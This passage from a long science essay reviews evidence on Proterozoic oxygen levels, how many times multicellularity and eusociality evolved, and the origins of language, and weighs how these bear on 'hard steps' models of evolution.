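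Other records also seem to show little change. There is no sign of widespread glaciation, although the Sun was fainter than today, and mountain building seems to have been weak. Palaeontologists have found only 30 to 40 kinds of eukaryote from the whole period, many of which lasted for hundreds of millions of years.

More recent work has found change within the period. Mukherjee, Large and colleagues (2018) report in *The Boring Billion, a slingshot for Complex Life on Earth* that the supply of trace elements in the sea varied, and note that multicellularity and sexual reproduction appeared during this time. Several studies have also found signs of higher oxygen about 1.4 billion years ago.

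### How geologists estimate ancient oxygen

Geologists mostly estimate past oxygen levels from proxies, chemical features of rocks that depended on oxygen when the rocks formed. The oldest proxy is iron, which dissolves in water without oxygen but turns into insoluble rust when oxygen is present. Some soils from the boring billion kept their iron, which led to an early estimate that oxygen was at least 1% of today's level. But the calculation depends on how much carbon dioxide was in the air, and Lyons and colleagues note that the best-preserved soils did lose iron.

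The form of the iron in marine mud shows whether the water just above it had oxygen. A large share of iron in pyrite, an iron sulphide, suggests that the water also contained poisonous hydrogen sulphide. Geologists infer from such evidence that most of the deep ocean had no oxygen and plenty of dissolved iron, and that the water along some coasts was rich in sulphide. The lack of oxygen in the deep ocean also puts an upper limit on oxygen in the air, because any more would have reached the deep sea. The first estimate of this limit was 40% of today's level, and later work lowered it to about 10% or less.

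Chromium isotopes in ancient marine mud are evidence of how much oxygen the air contained. Where soil has enough oxygen, manganese oxides form and make chromium soluble. The soluble chromium has a different mixture of isotopes, and rivers carry it to the sea, where mud preserves it. Many samples from the boring billion lack this altered mixture, which suggests less than 1% of today's oxygen and perhaps less than 0.1%. However, *Highly fractionated chromium isotopes in Mesoproterozoic-aged shales and atmospheric oxygen* (Canfield, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports a strongly altered mixture in rocks from South China, consistent with more than 1%.

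Another proxy is sulphate, which can incorporate oxygen from the air when sulphide minerals weather. Reactions high in the atmosphere leave that oxygen short of the isotope oxygen-17, by an amount that depends partly on the air's oxygen level. Two geochemists at Chengdu University of Technology used this signal to estimate that oxygen was at 0.1 to 1% of today's level, according to the Greek news report *Πώς οι αρχαίοι ωκεανοί παραπλάνησαν τους επιστήμονες* on enikos.gr.

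The most direct measurement of the air in this period comes from bubbles in 1.4-billion-year-old salt. A lake in what is now northern Ontario evaporated, trapping air and brine inside salt crystals (RPI, 2025). Justin Park and colleagues measured the gases, corrected for their different behaviour in air and brine, and found 3.7% of today's oxygen level and about ten times as much carbon dioxide as before industrialisation. The result depends partly on how much nitrogen the air contained. According to a figure caption in *Direct Constraints From 1.4 Ga Fluid Inclusions Reveal A Fair Climate* (Cowing, 2026), oxygen was above 1% of today's level if nitrogen's pressure was more than 0.2 bar, about a quarter of its present value. Park cautions that the salt may have captured a brief rise in oxygen.

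Researchers can also use models to estimate which oxygen levels would have been stable. When oxygen rises, it reacts faster with rocks, which removes more of it. *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* (Donoghue, Lenton and colleagues, 2025) describes a view in which this feedback held oxygen at around 10% of today's level.

| Evidence | What it reflects | Oxygen as a share of today's level |
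|---|---|---|
| Iron in ancient soils | Air in contact with the soil | At least 1% in early work, possibly less |
| Deep sea without oxygen | An upper limit for the air | 40% at first, later about 10% or less |
| Chromium isotopes | Weathering on land | From below 0.1% to above 1% |
| Oxygen-17 in sulphate | Air | 0.1 to 1% |
| Bubbles in salt | Air over one lake, 1.4 billion years ago | 3.7% |
| Models of rock weathering | The long-term balance of the air | Above 1%, perhaps about 10% |

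Kasting and Ji (2025), in *Atmospheric oxygen and methane on the early Earth*, give an overall range of 0.01% to 10%, a thousandfold difference. Some estimates may conflict because they come from different times, and oxygen could have risen and fallen repeatedly over a billion years. Others depend on uncertain assumptions about soils, rivers or the mixing of the sea. Chromium mainly indicates whether oxygen passed a threshold, and a missing signal could mean the chromium never left the soil.

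### How much oxygen animals needed

Low oxygen could have prevented animals from evolving only if there was less than they needed. The minimum that Mills and colleagues give, about 0.1 to 1% of today's level, comes mainly from the physiology of living animals. In a 2014 experiment by Daniel Mills and a different group, sponges survived at very low oxygen. Sponges suit such a test because they have simple bodies and belong to one of the oldest branches of animals. But a living sponge already has the genes and tissues of an animal, so its survival shows that an animal can live with little oxygen but doesn't establish whether the first animals could have evolved under those conditions.

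The minimum oxygen level that animals need lies in the middle of the range of published estimates for the atmosphere during the boring billion. Animals could not have lived in most places if oxygen was at 0.01% of today's level, but simple ones would have had enough at 3.7%.

A 2021 experiment by Bozdag and colleagues, which Mills and colleagues describe, suggests that a little oxygen might have been worse for the evolution of large bodies than none. Snowflake yeast, whose cells form clusters by staying attached after they divide, evolved at 0, 27 or 72% of today's oxygen level. Clusters became much larger at 0%, where the yeast could not use oxygen, and at 72%, where the yeast depended on it. At 27%, clusters stayed closer to their original size, especially in yeast that could live only by using oxygen.

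Diffusion offers a likely explanation. In a spherical cluster, oxygen enters at the surface and the cells use it up on the way in. If C is the concentration at the surface, D the rate of diffusion and q the rate at which each unit of volume uses oxygen, the largest radius at which oxygen still reaches the centre is

R = √(6DC/q).

The largest yeast cluster that oxygen can fully penetrate has a 39% smaller radius and a 77% smaller volume at 27% of today's oxygen than at 72%. Cells in the middle of a larger cluster get no oxygen, so small clusters have an advantage. This limit doesn't apply to yeast that doesn't use oxygen.

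The experiment may not apply to early animals. Their single-celled ancestors could probably live with or without oxygen, and probably had flagella, which could have stirred oxygen-rich water through a colony. The 27% treatment also had far more oxygen than most estimates for the boring billion. The experiment makes it plausible that scarce oxygen kept bodies small, which is a weaker claim than saying it kept animals from existing.

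### Life on an oxygenated seafloor

Fossils provide another way to test whether oxygen mattered. *Early fossil eukaryotes were benthic aerobes* (2026) used fossils from northern Australia, 1.75 to 1.4 billion years old, to examine whether the oldest eukaryotes lived where there was oxygen. The Brighter Side of News' *Ancient fossils suggest complex life got its start on an oxygenated seafloor* reports that eukaryotes appeared in 32 of the 56 fossil-bearing samples from seafloors with oxygen, but in only 3 of the 19 from seafloors without it. If oxygen had made no difference, about nine of those 19 samples should have contained eukaryotes.

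The comparison also suggests that these eukaryotes lived on the seafloor, because plankton from the surface would have sunk onto seafloors of both kinds. Leigh Anne Riedman and Susannah Porter, two of the researchers, suggest in UC Santa Barbara's *Early complex life clung to oxygenated seafloors* that this limited habitat could explain why eukaryotes stayed rare and showed little diversity for almost a billion years.

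This is better evidence for an environmental limit than the global estimates, because the fossils and the oxygen measurements come from the same rocks. But the evidence comes from one region, and it shows that oxygen levels restricted where eukaryotes lived, not that they prevented any eukaryotes from evolving into animals. The surface water also had oxygen, and Porter finds it striking that eukaryotes had not moved into it.

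### Nutrients and moving continents

If oxygen stayed low, something must have limited its production or increased its consumption. Many geochemists suspect that a shortage of phosphorus limited production. Today's plankton use about 106 atoms of carbon and 16 of nitrogen for every atom of phosphorus. Some microbes can take nitrogen from the air, but phosphorus reaches the sea mainly through the weathering of rocks.

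In a deep ocean full of dissolved iron, iron minerals would have trapped phosphorus and carried it into the mud. Less phosphorus meant less photosynthesis, less buried organic matter and less oxygen. Low oxygen in turn kept the deep water rich in iron, so this loop could have lasted for a very long time.

Lyons and colleagues consider low biological production likely, and the geologist Galen Halverson, quoted by CU Boulder, said that new data provided direct evidence for it. Whether phosphorus was the cause is less certain. Its concentration in marine rocks seems to rise later than other signs of change about 800 million years ago. The delay could mean that an increase in phosphorus was not the trigger, or that the deepest water gained oxygen late. According to SciTechDaily's *2 Billion-Year-Old Rocks Reveal How Life Helped Stabilize Earth’s Atmosphere* (2026), South African rocks suggest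 that phosphorus recycling helped the Earth keep its oxygen more than two billion years ago. If so, the loop must have started, or grown stronger, later.

Ariel Anbar and Andrew Knoll proposed in 2002 that a shortage of trace metals held back complex life. Microbes need molybdenum for the enzyme that takes nitrogen from the air, and sulphide-rich water removes molybdenum from the sea. With little usable nitrogen, algae would have struggled to grow. Rocks from the period suggest that molybdenum was scarce, but nobody knows whether it was scarce enough to limit life. Mukherjee and colleagues found the scarcest trace elements only between 1.8 and 1.4 billion years ago, so this shortage would explain less than half of the boring billion. They even suggest that the shortage put pressure on organisms to evolve.

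The movement of continents could have affected all of these nutrients. High mountains erode quickly and supply phosphorus to the sea, so weak mountain building would have kept phosphorus levels low. Volcanic activity and the splitting of continents could have caused short episodes of higher oxygen by adding nutrients, such as the episode about 1.4 billion years ago.

A more recent hypothesis is that the break-up of the supercontinent Nuna helped complex life evolve. According to EarthByte's *Earth's 'boring billion years' created the conditions for complex life*, Dietmar Müller and colleagues think the break-up reduced volcanic emissions of carbon dioxide and created more shallow seas, in which early eukaryotes evolved. Lyons and colleagues place the main rifting of Nuna about 1.4 billion years ago, over 300 million years after the oldest eukaryotic fossils. If that date is right, the break-up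 could have helped eukaryotes spread but could not have caused their first appearance. The tectonic explanation is also difficult to test, because one of the two hypotheses relies on a quiet Earth and the other on an active one.

### Did more oxygen produce animals, or animals more oxygen?

The case for oxygen depends most on what happened at the end of the boring billion. About 800 million years ago, carbon isotope ratios began to swing widely, and thick beds of sulphate minerals appeared. Chromium isotopes indicate more oxygen in the air, and iodine in limestone indicates more stable oxygen levels in shallow water. Eukaryotes changed at nearly the same time. The fossils include vase-shaped cells that probably ate other eukaryotes, and scales that may have protected against such predators. The oldest accepted chemical traces of sponges are between 717 and 635 million years old.

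Lyons and colleagues warn that the match in time doesn't establish a cause. They also describe a circular argument in older work, which used early animals as evidence that oxygen had risen and then used the rise to explain the animals.

Newer reconstructions make the match less neat. Uranium in marine rocks does not increase with the other signals, so the deep sea may have remained without oxygen. *Subtle Cr isotope signals track the variably anoxic Cryogenian interglacial period* also reports that oxygen did not rise in steady, one-way steps. The Chengdu geochemists date the rise of oxygen in the air much earlier, to between 1.3 and 1.0 billion years ago, and the rise in the sea to about 200 million years after that. If they are right, the air changed at least 300 million years before the oldest accepted traces of animals, and only the later change in the sea came close to them in time.

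The palaeontologist Nicholas Butterfield argues instead that there was enough oxygen for animals hundreds of millions of years before they appeared, and that animals then raised oxygen levels in the oceans. Filter feeders such as sponges could have done this by removing bacteria and loose organic matter from the water, which left microbes with less to decompose, so they used less oxygen. Animals that eat plankton also pack their waste into pellets that sink quickly, so more of it decays on or below the seafloor instead of in the water.

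The bubbles in the Ontario salt support the first part of his case, because they indicate oxygen at 3.7% of today's level, which is above the minimum for simple animals. Science News' *Coastal waters were an oxygen oasis 2.3 billion years ago* reports a similar conclusion from selenium in older rocks. It also reports a researcher's view that something other than oxygen must have held back the evolution of animals. But the older example is weak, because by Kay and colleagues' dates, cells had probably not yet acquired mitochondria. Without eukaryotic cells, animals could not have evolved at any oxygen level. A temporary rise in oxygen 1.4 billion years ago might also have ended before animals could use it.

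The second part of Butterfield's case fits the later changes better than the earlier ones. Animals could have caused the chemical changes of 800 million years ago only if they existed long before their oldest accepted traces, although algae might have contributed. Animals could have helped to oxygenate parts of the sea later, because some parts stayed low in oxygen well after animals had become important. Oxygen may have made larger and more active animals possible, and those animals may then have raised oxygen levels further.

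### The argument from global ice

About 720 million years ago, ice spread from the poles to the equator in the first of two glaciations often called Snowball Earth. The second ended about 635 million years ago, and large multicellular organisms became common afterward. Riedman and Porter suggest that the cold caused mass extinctions and left places in the ecosystem for survivors to occupy. If so, the ice would have ended a priority effect, in which established species keep newcomers out.

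The argument explains the spread of multicellular life better than its origin. Multicellular red algae existed over 300 million years before the ice, and new predators and protective scales also appeared before it. The sponge traces may date from the glacial period. Fossils are scarce between the two glaciations, so there was no immediate burst of new forms after the first one.

The effects of ice are also hard to separate from those of oxygen. Kasting and Ji suggest that a rise in oxygen triggered the cold by destroying methane, a greenhouse gas. If so, the rise in oxygen would have preceded both the glaciations and the spread of animals, and the ice need not have caused animals to spread.

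### A random wait or an imposed delay

The answer depends mostly on when the sea first had enough oxygen for animals. Suppose that LECA lived 1.7 billion years ago and the first animals 700 million years ago. If the sea had enough oxygen throughout that time, animals took a billion years to evolve once LECA existed and there was enough oxygen. If oxygen reached that level 1.4 billion years ago, they took 700 million years, and if it did so only 800 million years ago, they took 100 million.

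These waits differ in how well they fit a hard-steps model. If complex life has another billion years left, and animals and human intelligence were the only hard steps after suitable conditions began, the dates of those two steps should behave like random dates in the time available. If suitable conditions began 1.4 billion years ago, the first step has a 50% chance of coming within 700 million years. If they began 800 million years ago, it has only an 11% chance of coming within 100 million years. The first history is what a hard-steps model would predict, and the second is a little surprising but quite possible.

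The environment could also have slowed evolution without stopping it. If eukaryotes occupied a tenth of their later habitat, and their chance of producing animals each year was therefore a tenth as high, the boring billion offered only as many opportunities as 100 million later years. Hard steps would be spread evenly over opportunities rather than years, so a random date for a step in the past 1.8 billion years would have an 11% chance of falling in the boring billion, instead of 56%.

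The evidence best fits the view that conditions slowed the evolution of complex life without making it impossible. The Australian fossils suggest that early eukaryotes could live only on parts of the seafloor with enough oxygen, and low biological production would have kept their numbers down. There is no comparable evidence that animals could not have lived anywhere until 800 million years ago. A hard-steps calculation therefore should not treat the whole gap as a random wait at a constant rate, although some of it may have been one. The delay also depended partly on life itself, since microbes produced the oxygen and helped determine how much phosphorus stayed in the sea.

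## How often multicellularity and eusociality evolved

Many groups besides animals evolved bodies of many cells, some of them over a billion years earlier. This weakens the case that the origin of animals was a hard step, which rests on how long they took to appear. Colonies with helpers that do not breed also evolved repeatedly, in insects, shrimps and mole-rats. These repeats are evidence of how difficult a transition was, but they complicate measuring the intervals between transitions, because a transition that happened dozens of times has dozens of dates.

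### What the number of origins implies

*Genetics of a de novo origin of undifferentiated multicellularity* compares the independent origins to repeated runs of a natural experiment. To see what the runs imply, imagine many planets with the same history as the Earth up to the point where a step becomes possible. Let m be the average number of lineages per planet that later take the step. If lineages take it independently, the chance of exactly k origins on a given planet is

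e^(−m) · mᵏ/k!.

If m, the expected number of origins, were 1, the chance of 25 or more origins would be less than one in 10²⁵. So a step that happened 25 or more times must have been likely, at least for lineages in the same position as those that took it.

A single origin is much harder to interpret. If human ancestors had to take the step, observers will always find at least one origin, however improbable the step was. Given at least one, the chance of exactly one is

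m/(e^m − 1).

This is about 3% when m is 5, 58% when m is 1, and almost 100% for any much smaller value. A single origin is therefore evidence against a very easy step, but it hardly helps distinguish a step that happens on most planets from one that happens on one planet in a billion. An easy step can also look unique because other lineages that took it went extinct, or because competition from the first lineage to take it kept others from doing so.

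The argument from many origins depends on those origins being independent, but two lineages that evolved bodies separately can still rely on machinery that both inherited. Grosberg and Strathmann (2007), in *The Evolution of Multicellularity*, note that single-celled ancestors probably already had ways to stick together, exchange signals and trigger their own death. Niklas and Newman (2019), in *The many roads to and from multicellularity*, ask whether all the lineages share a predisposition from a common ancestor. *The Acrasis kona genome and developmental transcriptomes reveal deep origins* provides some evidence that they do. It reports extensive similarities in development between an amoeba whose cells gather into a fruiting body and multicellular groups that separated from it at least one to two billion years ago.

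The many origins therefore show that multicellularity was easy to evolve for cells that already had this machinery, but not how hard the machinery itself was to evolve.

### How many times multicellularity evolved

The most common figure for how many times multicellularity evolved is "at least 25". Ratcliff, Conlin and Herron (2022), in *Conclusion*, trace it to a 2004 analysis that used a family tree from 2003 and became widely known through Grosberg and Strathmann's review. They think the true number is far higher, because later work found at least 25 origins in the green algae alone.

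Lamża (2023), in *Diversity of 'simple' multicellular eukaryotes*, used explicit criteria to identify 45 independent lineages of multicellular eukaryotes. His six types of multicellularity range from cells that stay together after they divide, as in animals, to separate amoebae that come together, and include the reproductive structures of some parasites. He expects the total to be close to a hundred, since biologists know too little about many lineages to classify them. *Ancient reproductive modes and criteria of multicellularity* puts the minimum at about 50 for eukaryotes, with several dozen more among prokaryotes.

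Origins of multicellularity are harder to count when some lineages have lost it. If a multicellular ancestor has ten descendant lineages and seven of them return to single-celled life, the remaining three could look like three separate origins. Grosberg and Strathmann mention such losses in plants, fungi and bacteria.

Multicellularity was not inevitable, however. According to Macmillan's *The Phylogenetic Distribution of Multicellular Organisms*, a survey of 119 major groups of eukaryotes found simple multicellular members in 36. The other 83 are entirely single-celled.

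Stricter definitions reduce the count sharply. *The origins of multicellular organisms* counts ten origins among eukaryotes if the cells must stay connected and communicate: one for animals, three for fungi, and six for plants and various algae. Complex multicellularity, which also requires distinct tissues, is rarer. *1.63-billion-year-old multicellular eukaryotes from the Chuanlinggou Formation in North China* (Miao, Yin and colleagues, 2024) counts six or seven origins. *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants* (Madhani and Nejad Kourki, 2024) accepts at most 11 and considers only animals and plants uncontroversial. But Ratcliff and colleagues cite a study that found 8 to 11 complex origins in fungi alone, all of which used the same sets of genes.

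These disagreements are mostly about where to draw a line. *Evolution of Multicellular Complexity in The Dictyostelid Social Amoebas* treats complexity as a continuum, so any division between simple and complex is somewhat arbitrary. Even so, simple multicellularity evolved dozens of times on any broad definition, and all complex multicellular organisms are eukaryotes. Bacteria became multicellular much earlier than eukaryotes did but never evolved tissues. Ratcliff and colleagues say there is still no widely accepted explanation for this, although some biologists suspect that complex bodies needed the more elaborate gene regulation of eukaryotes.

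### The oldest multicellular organisms

*Stabilizing multicellularity through ratcheting* identifies filamentous cyanobacteria as the first lineage known to have become multicellular, between 2.45 and 2.25 billion years ago. Grosberg and Strathmann give a much earlier date, based on fossils of cyanobacteria-like filaments that are 3 to 3.5 billion years old. Some living cyanobacteria divide labour between cells that photosynthesise and cells that capture nitrogen, because oxygen from photosynthesis destroys the nitrogen-capturing enzyme.

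The oldest good evidence of multicellularity in eukaryotes is *Qingshania*, the possible green alga from North China. Miao and colleagues examined 278 specimens from a layer of shale about 40 metres below a bed of volcanic ash. Zircons in the ash are 1.635 billion years old, give or take 7 million years, so the fossils must be slightly older. Each is an unbranched row of cells, and some rows have more than 20. The longest fragment measures 0.86 millimetres, and the widest cells are almost 0.2 millimetres across. Four specimens contain a small round body that may be a spore.

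Some bacteria also form large filaments, so Miao and colleagues compared the chemistry of *Qingshania* with that of three kinds of fossil cyanobacteria from the same rock. All the fossils had been through the same heating, but the organic matter in *Qingshania* had a different composition. This supports the view that *Qingshania* was a eukaryote, though the comparison did not cover other kinds of bacteria.

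*Qingshania* greatly shortens the apparent gap between the first multicellular bacteria and the first multicellular eukaryotes. *The origin of multicellularity in cyanobacteria* suggested that cyanobacteria became multicellular possibly more than 1.5 billion years before eukaryotes did. Measured from cyanobacterial filaments at 2.45 to 2.25 Ga, the gap is now 0.6 to 0.8 billion years. *Qingshania* is also only 100 to 150 million years younger than the McDermott fossils, the oldest widely accepted eukaryotes.

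An older candidate comes from Gabon, where 2.1-billion-year-old shale contains structures several centimetres across, made largely of pyrite. Some authors list them as the oldest possible multicellular organisms. Miao and colleagues regard even their biological origin as uncertain, and the structures contain no preserved cells that could settle the question. If they were alive, they could have been bacterial colonies. By Kay and colleagues' dates, eukaryotes had only recently acquired mitochondria at that time, and LECA lived at least 300 million years later. The Gabon structures are therefore too doubtful to use for dating the transition.

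Fossils of multicellular eukaryotes become easier to find in rocks about a billion years old. They include the red alga *Bangiomorpha* (1.05 Ga), the green alga *Proterocladus* (about 0.95 Ga) and a possible fungus (about 0.89 Ga).

The oldest animal fossils are much younger, at about 600 million years. Molecular clocks usually put the last common ancestor of living animals between about 830 and 650 million years ago. That ancestor already had a body, so multicellularity must have evolved earlier on the animal line, after it split from the choanoflagellates, the closest living relatives of animals. Choanoflagellates are mostly single cells, but Ratcliff and colleagues describe one species that forms sheets and bends them to steer towards or away from light, and another that forms hollow spheres with bacteria inside. The ancestor they share with animals may have formed colonies too.

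### Making cells evolve into groups

Laboratory experiments have produced simple multicellular forms quickly. In one experiment that Grosberg and Strathmann describe, the single-celled alga *Chlorella vulgaris* lived with a small predator that swallowed its prey whole. Within 100 generations, the algae repeatedly evolved into colonies that the predator could hardly eat. The colonies kept forming after the researchers removed the predator, so the change was hereditary. Another alga, *Scenedesmus*, forms more colonies when it grows in water taken from a tank of predators. It can already form colonies and does so in response to a chemical cue, so it needs no new mutation.

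Matthew Herron and colleagues carried out a similar test in 2019 with *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*, a normally single-celled green alga. They exposed five populations to a filter-feeding predator, and two evolved multicellular structures within about 750 generations. The populations without predators did not.

The best-known experiment used baker's yeast without a predator. In 2012, William Ratcliff and colleagues reported growing ten populations in shaken tubes and starting a new culture each day from the cells that sank fastest. Clusters sink faster than single cells, so a mutant whose daughter cells stayed attached had an advantage. Within 60 days, branching, snowflake-shaped clusters had taken over all ten populations.

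Snowflake yeast also acquired a simple life cycle without any genes for one. As a cluster grows, its cells press against one another until a branch snaps off and starts a new cluster. The cells in a branch are close relatives, and a new cluster can even descend from a single cell. Most mutations therefore end up as differences between clusters instead of within them, which lets selection act on whole clusters.

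In 2023, Ozan Bozdag and colleagues reported that after about 600 rounds of selection, yeast that could not use oxygen had evolved clusters large enough to see with the naked eye, about 20,000 times their original size. The cells had become longer and their branches entangled, which made the clusters about 10,000 times tougher.

These experiments are good evidence that groups form easily when they have an advantage, though they probably make it look somewhat easier than it was. Fisher, Shik and Boomsma (2020), in *The evolution of multicellular complexity*, point out that ordinary baker's yeast already has several multicellular forms and belongs to a kingdom full of multicellular species. The experimenters also kept selection strong and constant. But the algae evolved groups under a more natural kind of selection, and a few hundred generations is still a very short time geologically. If a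 lineage stayed single-celled for hundreds of millions of years, it probably did so because groups had no lasting advantage, not because the right mutation never occurred.

The experiments are much weaker evidence about how tissues evolved. A snowflake cluster visible to the naked eye has no organs and nothing like embryonic development. Biologists have two main ideas about how development began. One is that ancestral cells may have taken different forms at different times, such as a swimmer and then a crawler, and later evolved to take those forms at the same time in different parts of a body. The other is that physical forces inside a group of cells may have produced patterns that selection later refined. Ratcliff and colleagues say that biologists still know little about how development evolves from nothing, and that nobody has directly tested whether selection for size makes organisms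 more complex.

Among living species, greater size alone seems to bring only a small increase in the number of cell types. Fisher and colleagues compared 126 species and found that the number of cell types rises as roughly the 0.11th power of the number of cells, so an organism with ten times as many cells has, on average, only about 29% more types.

### Whether animals were a harder step

In 2003, Szathmáry and the biologist Lewis Wolpert argued that multicellularity evolves easily but rarely leads to complex organisms. By their count, it had arisen more than 20 times but had produced complex organisms only in plants, animals and fungi. "Three hits in 3.5 billion years are not that many," they wrote. Grosberg and Strathmann reply that three is almost certainly too low, because red and brown algae evolved complex bodies separately. They agree that complex bodies faced obstacles that biologists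 understand less well.

The comparison with 3.5 billion years also exaggerates how hard it was to evolve complex bodies. If they required eukaryotic cells, the relevant period began with the last eukaryotic common ancestor (LECA), perhaps 1.7 billion years ago. Six or seven origins in that time would be too many for a hard step in Carter's sense.

The case for treating animals separately is that their cells have no walls. Mills and colleagues explain that animal cells can swallow other cells, which animals use for feeding, immunity and development. Plants, seaweeds and mushrooms cannot do this. The lack of walls also creates a risk. Grosberg and Strathmann point out that a mutant plant cell stays where it formed, while a mutant animal cell can move through the body and multiply elsewhere at the body's expense. Animals may therefore have needed stronger controls over such cells before they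 could become large.

Mills and colleagues doubt that animals are uniquely complex, since at least four other living lineages have comparably complex bodies. They add that extinction or competition could explain why no other animal-like group exists today.

Much of this dispute depends on how narrowly one describes the event, since any lineage becomes unique if the description includes enough of its features. For a hard-steps model, the description should include only the features that intelligence required. Animals are one of at least five successes if any complex body would have been enough, but the only success if intelligence required muscles and nerves, which no plant or fungus has evolved. The second seems more plausible, because rigid cell walls would make fast movement difficult. Animals should therefore remain a possible hard step, separate from multicellularity in general, though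 it is impossible to tell from a single case whether the step was slightly or extremely unlikely.

### How many times eusociality evolved

Termites and ants each evolved eusociality once, while bees and wasps evolved it several times. Some aphids and thrips and at least one beetle have also evolved colonies with helpers. Outside the insects, snapping shrimps that live inside sponges evolved eusociality at least three times. The usual examples among mammals are the naked mole-rat and the Damaraland mole-rat, which probably evolved it separately. On a broad definition, eusociality has evolved one to two dozen times in total.

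A strict definition excludes most of these. West and colleagues accept higher termites, leafcutter ants and honeybees but reject cooperative vertebrates. This would exclude mole-rats, since a mole-rat helper can become a breeder if the queen dies. According to *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, the biologist Jacobus Boomsma instead requires workers to commit irreversibly to their role before they become adults and to have bodies that differ from the queen's. Only a few insect lineages meet these requirements.

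The first known cases of eusociality are recent compared with multicellularity. Termite fossils go back about 130 million years, and molecular clocks put the group's origin at about 150 million. The oldest known ant fossil is about 113 million years old, and ants are probably somewhat older, based on molecular clocks. Eusociality in the group that contains honeybees and bumblebees probably began 80 to 90 million years ago. Some sweat bees evolved it only about 20 million years ago, and shrimp evolved it even later.

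The definition of eusociality affects the dates as well as the count. If only higher termites qualify, the date for termites is about 100 million years later, and ants become the first eusocial animals.

### Where these transitions happen

Obligate multicellularity and eusociality have both evolved mainly in groups of close relatives. Suppose that a helper raises b additional siblings but gives up c offspring of its own. Hamilton's rule then favours helping when

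b · r_sib > c · r_off,

where r_sib is the helper's relatedness to its siblings and r_off its relatedness to its own offspring. In a clone of cells, both are 1. In most animals with two parents that mate for life, both are 1/2. In either case they cancel, and helping spreads whenever b is greater than c. If the mother instead mates with two males that father equal numbers of young, r_sib falls to an average of 3/8, and a helper must raise more than four siblings for every three offspring it gives up.

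West and colleagues find that living species fit this pattern. Cells became permanently dependent on a larger body only where daughter cells stayed with the parent cell. Obligate eusociality evolved only where offspring stayed to help a parent that was monogamous or reproduced asexually. Queens in some species now commonly mate with several males, but this behaviour evolved after workers had specialised.

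Multicellular groups that form by aggregation have been less successful than those whose cells stay together after division, which include at least five large and ancient groups. When separate amoebae gather, unrelated cells may join, and some of them can become spores while others die to build the stalk. The *Acrasis* study counts eight known origins of aggregation among eukaryotes, most of them confined to a few closely related species. The main exception is a group of slime moulds that has over 150 species and is perhaps 300 to 600 million years old.

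The environment helps determine how groups form. Fisher and colleagues analysed 14 origins of multicellularity in eukaryotes. In all eight that happened in water, daughter cells stayed attached after division, compared with two of the six on land. Six of the eight aquatic lineages became permanently multicellular, but only one of the six on land did. This may be because currents carry loose cells apart, so aquatic cells can live in a group only if they stay attached. Fourteen origins is a small sample, and fungi are difficult to classify on both counts.

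Relatedness cannot explain when these transitions happened, because dividing cells have always produced close relatives, and most of them separate. Staying together must also bring some benefit, and West and colleagues find similar benefits in multicellular groups and eusocial colonies. Cells in a group are harder to eat, and termites and aphids can defend a nest together. Ants, bees and wasps benefit mainly from sharing the care of young, which can continue if one adult dies.

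Families have a source of conflict that clones lack. If the queen dies, a worker that replaces her raises offspring of her own, to which she is related by 1/2 in most animals. If a sister takes over instead, the worker raises nieces and nephews, to which she is related by only 1/4. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* argues that disputes over who succeeds the queen were therefore an obstacle to the origin of eusociality. The first multicellular organisms had no such obstacle, because their cells were genetically identical.

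Sex may have made complex bodies easier to evolve. Biologists often explain the single-cell stage at the start of an animal's life as an adaptation that limits conflict among its cells. Madhani and Nejad Kourki suggest that multicellular organisms instead inherited this stage from single-celled ancestors that already reproduced sexually, since egg and sperm can fuse only as single cells. If they are right, one transition on the 1995 list made another easier. But *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* infers that the ancestors of animals, fungi and plants did not always pass through a single cell between generations. Its data are sparse, and its reconstruction depends heavily on which living species it includes.

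### Which date to use

The length of the interval before multicellularity depends more on which date is chosen than on any error in the dates. The table uses Kay and colleagues' estimate that LECA lived between 1.80 and 1.67 billion years ago.

| Date for multicellularity | Interval after LECA |
|---|---|
| Filamentous cyanobacteria, 2.45–2.25 Ga | None: 450 to 780 million years before LECA |
| *Qingshania*, 1.63 Ga | About 35 to 165 million years |
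| Last common ancestor of living animals, 830–650 Ma | About 840 to 1,150 million years |
| Oldest animal fossils, 600 Ma | About 1,070 to 1,200 million years |

The earliest origin in any lineage is the right date for the appearance of multicellular life on Earth, but a poor one for measuring the intervals between major transitions, because the first of many origins tends to come early. Using it can even place multicellularity before eukaryotes in the sequence, since cyanobacteria formed filaments before eukaryotes had fully evolved.

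The best origin of multicellularity to use is the one on the human lineage, where the interval between transitions is a real waiting time. No fossil shows when the ancestors of animals first formed permanent groups, so the date should be given as a range, from about 830 to 600 million years ago. The true date could be even earlier if the animal stem lineage was multicellular long before the last common ancestor of living animals.

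Eusociality does not belong in a series limited to human ancestry. A full list can include it at about 150 million years ago, the approximate age of termites, with a note that it kept arising independently until a few million years ago.

An author has to apply the same rule to every entry, because switching rules partway through a list could make evolution appear to speed up or slow down. The interval between the first multicellular eukaryotes and the first eusocial animals is almost 1.5 billion years, but it is between 450 and 680 million years if the origin of animals is used as the earlier event.

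## When language and cumulative culture began

Multicellularity and eusociality evolved many times, but only one living species has language, the last entry on the 1995 list.

Speech leaves no fossils, so researchers date language from genomes, skulls, tools and ornaments. Their estimates run from well over a million years ago to about 100,000 years ago. They disagree in large part because some date the biological capacity for language, while others date the first use of words or the origin of modern syntax.

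### Why language counts as an inheritance system

An animal with a fixed set of calls has only as many messages as it has calls. People combine words, so the number of possible messages grows very quickly with length. A speaker who knows 1,000 words has 1,000 one-word messages, up to a million two-word messages, and up to

1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰

ten-word messages. Even if only one in a trillion of these made sense, there would be about ten million for each person who has ever lived. Language therefore has what Szathmáry calls unlimited heredity. A message becomes part of an inheritance when listeners remember it and repeat it to others, as they do with a recipe or a law.

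He links each of his three stages of language to a change in how people cooperated. He associates the first words with *Homo erectus*, which had reached Eurasia by about 1.8 Ma, and with confrontational scavenging, in which groups drove predators away from large carcasses. Someone who found a carcass had to recruit others who could not see it, so even a few words would have helped. Three people would probably fail to drive off a pride of lions, ten might succeed, and a twentieth person would add little. When the benefit rises this steeply around a certain group size, cooperation can last without punishment or repeated dealings between the same people, because a person whose help turns failure into success gains by joining in.

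In the second stage, people used a simple protolanguage, and grandmothers passed on knowledge as well as helping to feed their grandchildren. Szathmáry thinks this may have been critical for the origin of efficient teaching. The third stage brought syntax and competition between groups with different customs. Language also let people negotiate who would do which job, which no insect colony can do. The scenario explains why each stage might have been useful, but it links only the early stages to a species and gives no stage a firm date.

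### When living populations separated

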